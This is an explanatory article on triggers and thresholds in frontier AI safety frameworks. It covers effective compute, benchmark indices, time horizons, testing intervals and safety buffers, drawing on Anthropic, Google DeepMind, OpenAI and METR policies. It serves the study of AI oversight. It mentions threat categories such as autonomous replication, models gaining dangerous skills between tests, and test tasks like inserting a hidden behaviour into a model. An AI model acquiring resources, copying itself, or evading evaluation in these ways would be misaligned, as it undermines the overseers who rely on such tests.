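# Relative and absolute capability triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks

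## What triggers do in a safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to the results. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, wrote in its first framework about models directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Frameworks usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves or automate AI research.

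Under most frameworks, a condition called the review trigger requires the developer to assess a model, for example by giving it tasks that a person planning serious harm would need done. The developer uses the results to judge whether the model has a dangerous capability or is close to one. If so, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before proceeding.

A relative trigger requires the developer to review a new model if it exceeds an earlier one by a stated amount or degree. An absolute threshold is a described capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, that calls for a response regardless of what earlier models could do. The two mostly serve different purposes, and a single framework can use both.

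### Where the frameworks came from

The idea was developed at ARC Evals, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. In its September 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the group proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improved. A good policy would cover these limits, the protections, the procedures for catching early warning signs, the response (including a pause if necessary), and a way for outsiders to check that the developer complies. The group hoped to persuade both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that halts development only on evidence of danger. The group did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

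Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September. ARC Evals had advised on it, and Anthropic credited the group with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens, with stricter security and release rules at each higher level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It used new terminology, but the Federation of American Scientists observed in *Scaling AI Safely* that its structure was close to the ARC Evals outline.

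Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes three steps: to identify the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in severe harm, to test models often enough to have warning before a model reaches that level, and to apply a mitigation plan once a model passes the early-warning tests.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists firms from China and the United Arab Emirates among them. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Signatories commit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable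 without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

Not all of the signatories published a framework. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 METR counted twelve, and its latest count, in December 2025, was also twelve. The other nine are from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published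 a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The number of frameworks is a poor guide to their quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone.

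### One model, from trigger to safeguards

A hypothetical developer sells access to a model called Heron 2, which it tested thoroughly before release. Its framework requires it to fully assess any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model it fully assessed. The framework also requires it to add heavy safeguards to any model that could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

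A full assessment is the thorough dangerous-capability testing and analysis that a framework requires, as opposed to a quick check such as an automated quiz. The reference model, here Heron 2, is the earlier model that the developer compares a new one against. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, or roughly how much compute the same model would have needed without those improvements. If the developer trains its next model with twice the compute and methods that are two and a half times as efficient, effective compute grows five-fold.

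The developer first releases Heron 2.1, which has 1.5 times the effective compute of Heron 2. That is below the fourfold threshold, so a quick check is enough. The next model, Heron 3, has five times the effective compute of Heron 2 and requires a full assessment. So far, the developer has established only that Heron 3 has much more effective compute than Heron 2, not that it is dangerous.

The testers begin with a quick multiple-choice exam in virology. Heron 3 scores well, so they move on to slower tests. They prepare a copy of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions, give it search tools and expert prompts, and run a trial in which one group of volunteers plans laboratory work with the model and another plans it without. Trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing is called elicitation. Many of its methods come from post-training, which is everything a developer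 does to improve a model after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). In 2023, Anthropic described both testing in stages, where a thorough test follows only if a simple one gives reason to run it, and comparing people with and without access to a model.

The developer then compares each test result with a warning level, which it has set below the point of real danger because tests are imperfect. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. If Heron 3 stays under the warning levels, the developer releases it with the existing safeguards and reports the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests. (Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required a periodic Risk Report, which analyzes the risks of all its models in scope.) Heron 3 then replaces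 Heron 2 as the point of comparison for later models. A reference model that is replaced by newer ones in this way is called a rolling reference. If the framework had named Heron 2 as the permanent point of comparison, Heron 2 would be a fixed reference.

Suppose instead that the volunteers with Heron 3 do so much better than the others that the testers judge the model has crossed the bioweapons threshold. How the model compares with Heron 2 no longer matters. The developer has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model without its restrictions. It also has to limit what users can get out of the model, for instance through refusals and monitoring. It has to wait until it can do both.

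In its first policy, Anthropic described what it would do in each case at this last step. If the necessary security measures already existed, the company would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write a new test and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was in fact close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already passed that level during training, the company would immediately lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

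### When to look and when to act

In the Heron case, the four-fold rule determined when the developer had to test the model, and the bioweapons threshold determined when it had to act. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other. It can have five times the effective compute of its predecessor and still be of no use to a terrorist. It can also gain a dangerous skill in a modest update and cross the threshold when no rule requires the test that would reveal it. An absolute threshold has practical effect only on models that somebody tests, so a weak trigger weakens the whole framework.

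METR's survey lists the capabilities that call for safeguards under one heading and the timing and frequency of evaluations under another. Most of the relative triggers appear under the second. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has increased six-fold. Amazon re-evaluates a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its capabilities.

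This division of labour has exceptions. Magic, a small developer of coding models, used a fixed score to decide when it needed fuller testing. Once its models passed 50% on a public coding benchmark, it would have to build a full system of dangerous-capability tests before developing the models much further. G42, of Abu Dhabi, uses a comparison to help decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If the model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model already shown to fall below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own does too. A relative measure therefore helps determine whether G42 must act, and it is only as reliable as the earlier assessment of the outside model.

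The Seoul commitments are much firmer about how developers respond to thresholds than about when they assess their models. Signatories must set thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches them. They must assess a model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The commitments let each developer decide how much a released model may change before it needs a new assessment.

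Weakness in either testing or acting on the results can undermine a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the fuller frameworks of five large developers for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without these, a company may test diligently and still have no settled rule for what a bad result obliges it to do. In 2023, METR was equally worried about evaluations that miss early warnings and evaluations that constantly raise false alarms. A company that keeps stopping for false alarms will be tempted to loosen its rule for when to stop.

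### Why developers do not fully test everything

A developer that fully assessed every version of every model would hardly need a trigger. It could test every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at intervals during training, but Anthropic gave practical reasons in 2023 for not doing so. Models come in discrete sizes, so testers do not see capability rise smoothly. Testing a model in the middle of training takes effort, and a serious evaluation can take a long time because it will probably involve fine-tuning. The company expected the attack-testing required before release at its next safety level to take at least many dozens of hours of world-class experts' time per subject. Few people have this expertise, and repeating the tests at every checkpoint would take up all their time.

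Tests can also understate a model's capabilities. A half-trained model may do badly because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that would bring them out, and its performance may not rise in step with compute. The commercial version of a model may also do badly, because its trained refusals hide knowledge that a thief could recover. Anthropic therefore counted a dangerous capability as present if further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost would bring it out. Finding that out takes skilled elicitation. Hurried tests that miss a capability offer no protection, however many are run, and may reassure people who ought to be worried.

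Developers have mostly settled on testing in two tiers. In Microsoft's version, which METR quotes, a lighter "leading indicator" assessment runs during pre-training (the main training run), when it ends, and before deployment. Only models that show frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment. Meta likewise runs an initial set of evaluations on an early checkpoint and tests further if the results warrant it. This approach reduces the amount of testing, but if the first tier misses a model's frontier capabilities, that model never gets the deeper assessment.

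A full assessment also goes out of date, even when nobody retrains the model. Better prompts and tools can make the same weights more capable, so the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. For this reason, several developers also limit the time between evaluations. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months as well as after every four-fold increase in effective compute, and Microsoft repeats its lighter assessment at least every six months. Nobody can dispute how much time has passed, but a relative trigger needs a measure of how far a model has advanced, and developers have had trouble finding a good one.

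## Measuring how much a model has advanced

Developers first used effective compute to measure how much a model had advanced. Anthropic's 2023 definition adjusts compute for improvements in pre-training and fine-tuning techniques. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* used the term for a single figure combining model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and compute.

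Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the arithmetic:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain

Physical training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If a new way of filtering training data lets a developer reach last year's level with half the operations, the gain is two.

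Suppose a developer trains a model with twice the physical compute of its reference model, and estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 1.5 and better post-training by 1.4. The model's effective compute is then 2 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 4.2 times the reference model's. Under a four-fold trigger it needs a full assessment, although physical compute only doubled. The developer can count the operations in a training run, but it has to estimate the gains from algorithms and post-training. If it had estimated the post-training gain at 1.3, the total would have been 3.9, and a quick check would have been enough.

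A large increase in effective compute can be modest by other measures. Google estimated that a six-fold increase corresponds to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the amount of training data. Under this rule, raising both by a factor of 2.45 multiplies compute by six.

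### Reading effective compute from test loss

To use the measure, a developer has to convert a finished model's performance into an amount of compute. In 2023, Anthropic suggested using cross-entropy loss on a test set as a proxy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

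The developer trains several models of different sizes with its old methods and plots their loss against their training compute. The points usually lie close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law, which the developer can extend to larger models. It then measures the new model's loss on the same text. The new model's effective compute is the amount of compute at which the old curve reaches that loss. If the reference model took 100 units of compute, and the old methods would have needed 300 to match the new model's loss, effective compute has tripled.

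The developer in the example would probably get 3 instead of 4.2, because doubling the compute and improving the algorithms by half should lower the loss as much as tripling the compute used in the old training run. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools or work through problems, but none of that has to make it better at predicting ordinary text. The model would therefore pass a four-fold trigger under the definition but not under the proxy. Anthropic's separate three-month trigger for improvements in fine-tuning and tools would eventually apply to the model, but it doesn't measure how large those improvements were.

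Loss is also an average over the whole test set. Few passages in a general collection of text concern growing viruses or breaking into computer networks, so a model could get much better at either while its average loss barely changed. Outsiders cannot check the figure unless the developer gives them the test set, the compute of each training run and the curve for the old methods. As Epoch AI notes, the public often does not even know how much compute went into a model.

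Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, tied the measurement more closely to specific risks by using performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. A virology test, for example, is better evidence about biological weapons risk than general loss is. The policy sets the threshold at a four-fold difference in effective compute, so the developer still has to convert a gap in test scores into a ratio of compute, which requires another fitted curve. For fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, the policy uses six months of calendar time because Anthropic did not yet have a more precise measure of their effect.

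### Capability from outside pre-training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a metric called the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute C and record its score after adding an improvement, such as a web browser or a better prompt. They then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

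One case in the survey is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

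The gains varied greatly with the task. Toolformer was not significantly better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. In majority voting, a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Combined with cleaner training data, this was worth a factor of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks and more than 6 on two broader science benchmarks. A developer that enters a single post-training factor of 1.4 into the formula is therefore averaging very different numbers. It is also assuming that its algorithmic and post-training gains help with the same tasks. If they don't, no task has improved by the full product of the two factors.

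Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often give only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single figure. They found that asking a model to reason step by step produced smaller gains in more recent models.

Post-training has since become much more important. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

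OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how a model can advance without an increase in training compute. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments than the company could manage with its rivals so close. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again. But it also found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. They would not have set off a four-fold trigger based on physical compute alone, even with GPT-4 as a fixed reference.

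Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which retained 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. In such a case, most of the efficiency gain comes from the larger model's training, and distillation does not let the developer exceed the larger model's capabilities. The developer also has to decide whether to count the larger model's training compute as part of the small model's, and the two totals can differ by a factor of thirty.

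Effective compute leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when it answers. One method in the 2023 survey generates 100 candidate solutions and submits the one that a second model rates highest. After release, users can pay for more attempts or longer reasoning and get better results from the same weights.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch index

A developer could avoid the conversion into compute by comparing benchmark scores directly. If the questions are public and the model is available, outsiders can repeat the test. But ten points on one benchmark may represent a much larger advance than ten points on another, and developers can tune their models to do well on familiar tests. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest benchmarks available in late 2025. By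 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A later model could score at most 2.4 points higher, however much more capable it was.

To get a scale that lasts longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The expected score is

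score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Their fit gives GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.3 and slope 5, GPT-4.5 would score about 26% and GPT-5 about 85%. A computer finds the numbers that best match 1,324 known scores of 179 models. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

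The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates continuously, uses the same method but rescales the results to larger numbers. On the index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. One point is therefore about 1/24 of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On its own, a point does not correspond to any particular task or danger.

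An advantage of using the index as a trigger is that outsiders can calculate it, because the code is public, the fit takes seconds, and much of the data comes from published results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the technique as a great empirical success. The index's main weakness is that it reduces a model to one number. Claude models, for example, do better on a well-known coding benchmark than their overall capability would suggest, and worse on one that involves images. A sudden gain in one dangerous skill could therefore change a model's score very little, especially since the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

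The number also depends on which benchmarks the compilers include. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with three or fewer benchmark scores, so outsiders may have to wait until after a release to place a new model on the scale. A developer can run the benchmarks earlier, but it would have to choose a version of the index in advance and keep to it, because new data can change the scores of old models.

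### Time horizons

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR's headline figure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

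Time horizons, measured in hours of work, are easier to interpret than index points, though the two are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. In their formula, the horizon is proportional to exp(3.69 × C), where C is the capability number, so a one-point gain on the Epoch index corresponds very roughly to a horizon one-sixth longer. In their data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every four months.

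A trigger based on time horizon would miss a model that had improved mainly at biology, because the tasks test other skills. Long horizons are also hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had already estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When a new model and its reference model are both above 16 hours, nobody can tell whether one has two or ten times the horizon of the other. METR would need longer tasks, and timing people on work that takes days is slow and expensive.

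METR is independent of the developers, which makes its figures more credible than a company's own. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, so outsiders often cannot check the model's time horizon while the developer is deciding whether to run a full assessment.

### How much compute an advance is worth

A developer that keeps effective compute as its unit has to know how much compute a given gain in capability represents. Ho and colleagues estimated this with the equation

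C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations in training, k is the return on additional compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models in each family in the same way at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The separate families gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

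The equation gives a ratio of exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28, for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are 0.56 units apart. GPT-5 probably took less physical compute than GPT-4.5, but by this rough calculation it had 28 times the effective compute. The values of k for individual Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the ratio could be anywhere from 16 to over 100. That whole range is far above four, so the choice of k would not have mattered. It would matter for a model only 0.2 units ahead of its reference model, which has advanced 5.3-fold with the lowest k and 2.7-fold with the highest.

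Several other estimates of progress in methods are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists estimates from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, all between three- and four-fold a year. The Epoch AI estimate, from 2024, covers only pre-training and uses data that end in 2023.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives much higher estimates, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, the study tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measures how quickly this minimum fell. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expects a fall of about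 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said the method seemed unreliable because the detailed results included annual factors from about 1.2 to about 19,000. The critic also blamed the high average on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew this second claim. The wide spread is still a good reason to prefer the median.

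The MIRI study is also of limited use for safety triggers because it measures how much compute later developers need to match a capability level that someone has already reached, which they can do partly by training on an existing model's output. A relative trigger usually concerns a developer's own newest model. Assessing how far that model has advanced requires knowing how well the old methods would have worked with more compute, and nobody trains a frontier model with outdated methods to find out. Developers are in a better position to estimate this because they can run smaller experiments and extrapolate, while outsiders have to compare models that differ in many ways at once.

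| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction in compute per year | Range | Time to a four-fold gain with no extra physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate listed by Epoch AI | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× | 7 months |
| MIRI, overall expectation | Catching up, with post-training | 20× | 2–200× | 6 months |

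The times in the last column are calculated from the central estimates. At 2-fold a year, the bottom of the range in the last two rows, a four-fold gain would take two years. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with research on image recognition. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They might never reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to account for almost all of the progress.

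Even an accurate estimate of an efficiency gain might not hold for models of every size. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer that measures a gain of 1.5 in small experiments may therefore get a considerably larger gain in its full training run.

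Physical compute has also been growing, which shortens all of these times. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a rough estimate from Anthropic's policy that the effective compute of the most capable models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a four-fold increase takes less than five months.

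## How often to test, and how much margin to leave

A developer that tests a model at intervals may not learn that it has become dangerous until the next test. In 2023, Anthropic tried to prevent this by choosing a testing interval and a safety buffer together. It would test for dangerous capabilities after every four-fold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also aim to set each warning level so that a model that had just reached it would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

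### Why the buffer has to be larger than the interval

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. With a six-fold buffer, the warning level is 100/6, or about 17 units. In the worst case, the developer tests the model just below 17 units, continues training, and does not test again until effective compute has quadrupled to about 67 units. That test triggers the warning, and the developer stops training with effective compute still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

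The general condition is

interval × unmeasured gain ≤ buffer

The interval is the growth in effective compute that the developer allows between tests. The unmeasured gain is any other improvement in the model that the developer has not counted when it stops. If the interval is 4x and the buffer is 6x, the unmeasured gain can be at most 1.5x (6 ÷ 4).

Each test is timed relative to the previous one, but the warning level is fixed. A developer that starts with a model of 1 unit of compute tests at 4, 16 and 64 units and compares every result with the same level of 17. Wherever it starts below that level, the first model to raise the warning will have between 17 and 67 units, so repeated four-fold steps don't increase the possible overshoot. Releasing models in small steps does not postpone the test either. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the company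 measured the four-fold increase from the model it had most recently tested. Four releases, each with 1.5 times the compute of the one before, therefore produce about a five-fold increase and require a test.

The arithmetic also depends on testing during long training runs. If the next model will have 20 times the effective compute of the last one tested, the developer has to pause and test at four times and again at 16 times. If it waited for the finished model, it could go from 16 units to 320 without a warning. Anthropic planned to fine-tune half-trained models before testing them, and it relied on the buffer to cover the remaining error.

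### What uses up the margin

Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval partly so that training could continue during testing. If a training run uses compute at a constant rate and reaches the four-fold mark after 40 days, it reaches the six-fold mark after 60, so the testers have 20 days to finish, provided that nothing else has used any of the margin.

Post-training improvements use up some of the margin. Anthropic later estimated, informally, that they were equivalent to tripling effective compute each year, or multiplying it by about 1.3 every three months. At that rate, the model in the worst case would reach 87 units by its next test instead of 67, leaving room for an error of only about 15%. The calculation assumes that the last test used every technique then available, so only techniques invented later reduce the margin. Anthropic's rule that testers should use the best elicitation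 methods they knew of was meant to ensure this.

If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, the model is already more capable than they measured, even before it is scaled further. Suppose a model has 33 units of effective compute but performs in testing like one with just under 17. The developer sees no warning and allows another four-fold increase, which takes the model to 133 units and past the dangerous level before the next test is due.

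The table shows the level a model can reach by its next test, as a percentage of the dangerous level, if the buffer is six-fold and the model was just below the warning level at its last test.

| Unmeasured gain | Test every 2× | Test every 4× | Test every 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 1.3 (three months of post-training) | 43% | 87% | 130% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 150% |
| 1.7 (six months of post-training) | 57% | 113% | 170% |
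| 2 (tests bring out half the model's ability) | 67% | 133% | 200% |

If Anthropic discovered after release that a model could pass tests it had earlier failed, the company planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check how existing customers were using it. Anthropic expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### Turning a factor of six into a pass mark

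A test score doesn't by itself show how far a model is from being dangerous. To set a warning level six-fold below the dangerous level in effective compute, a developer has to know how scores rise with effective compute, including in models that nobody has built yet.

Suppose a model is dangerous when it can complete 80% of a set of tasks, and scores have been rising by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. A buffer of six-fold growth is about 2.6 doublings, so the warning level should be 26 points lower, at 54%. But if scores start to rise by 20 points per doubling, 26 points take only 1.3 doublings, or 2.5-fold growth. That is less than the four-fold testing interval, so a model can go from below the warning level to above the dangerous one between two tests.

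A sudden jump in capability is worse. If a long task requires ten separate skills, a model with nine of them may score zero until it acquires the tenth, so no pass mark on that task would give advance warning. Testers can look for simpler skills that should appear earlier, as Anthropic did for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running.

Anthropic's first policy listed five example tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, including fine-tuning an open model to insert a hidden behaviour and adding a feature to a web program. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. The warning level was half the tasks, which meant passing three of the five. Chance still affects the result, because a model that succeeds 10% of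 the time will fail all ten tries in about a third of cases.

Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the 50% mark to implement the safety buffer, but it published no calculation connecting a 50% success rate with a factor of six. The policy's main text used the same rate to define the capability that called for stronger safeguards so, read literally, it left no gap between the warning and that capability. The company's later report on Claude 3 Opus used the terms "yellow line" and "red line". A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* found the terms confusing and guessed that the yellow line was supposed to be at least six-fold below the red one.

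### The intervals that Google and OpenAI chose

In its May 2024 framework, Google aimed to test its models after every six-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In a footnote, it set a buffer of the same size. It wanted to be confident that a model would set off the early-warning tests before it was within a six-fold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a dangerous capability.

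The buffer was therefore the same size as the interval. A model tested just below the warning level could grow six-fold and reach the dangerous level just as the next test was due. If fine-tuning had improved in the meantime, the model would already be past that level. Google's footnote set a minimum buffer, so its testers could place the warning levels lower. The footnote also gave a good general definition of a warning level, as the point at which a model may become dangerous before the next round of tests. A developer that follows this definition has to lower the warning level whenever it lengthens the interval.

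OpenAI (2023) chose a much shorter interval in its beta framework. It would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not state a buffer. With tests at every doubling, a three-fold buffer would leave the same margin of 1.5 that Anthropic had with a six-fold buffer.

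Testing at two-fold rather than four-fold intervals doubles the number of rounds, from three to six over 64-fold growth. Anthropic thought the extra testing might become worthwhile as the risks grew, and its 2023 policy suggested testing at every doubling for its higher safety levels, or using a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

OpenAI relied on forecasts, while the other two relied on a buffer. If it expected a model to reach the "high" risk level in any category, it would tighten security by the time the model got there. A team would study how dangerous capabilities grew with scale and send monthly reports to the company's leadership. Good forecasts could give at least as much notice as a numerical buffer. But outsiders had no figure to check the forecasts against, and the framework did not say what counted as a major breakthrough.

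### The first year of the Anthropic protocol

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy in the first year, and reported that it had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation. At a factor of three a year, three days of post-training progress adds less than 1%.

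Some of the tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a factor of five, so omitting even one could use up a margin of 1.5 several times over.

The review also disclosed that the tests in one unnamed domain had not been designed to establish the six-fold buffer. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. That limitation is not specific to one domain, so it casts some doubt on the six-fold figure in the others too.

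Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, because its models were still well short of the thresholds and capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. This defence is reasonable, since a developer whose model is 50-fold below the dangerous level can misjudge that gap by a factor of five and still have room for a four-fold increase. However, the evidence for the size of the gap came partly from the tests that left out some techniques. Anthropic also conceded that it might in future need to predict the buffer quantitatively.

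### The end of the numerical buffer

In a new version of its policy, published at the same time as the review, Anthropic kept the four-fold interval, removed the six-fold buffer, and allowed six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements to accumulate before a full assessment, instead of three. It said the three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It still hoped to have a buffer eventually, but said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large it should be.

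Anthropic estimates that post-training gains amount to a factor of three a year, or about 1.7 in six months. Combined with a fourfold increase in effective compute between tests, that gives a factor of 6.8, so the old buffer would have been too small for the new six-month interval.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to show, after a full assessment, that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely available post-training methods improved surprisingly fast. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Staff also had to estimate informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual four-fold increase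 until stronger safeguards were ready.

If the estimates are good, this method is better than using a single number for every risk, because a developer can leave more room where capabilities are rising quickly. But nobody can tell from the four-fold interval alone whether the next test will come in time. That also depends on how far below the threshold the last model was, and Anthropic described estimating this gap as an open research question. It found estimating how much others might improve a model in the months after testing equally difficult.

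A critic commenting on the announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the change replaced test results with the personal judgement of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the new Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. A chief executive has a strong incentive to release models. The critic also asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks.

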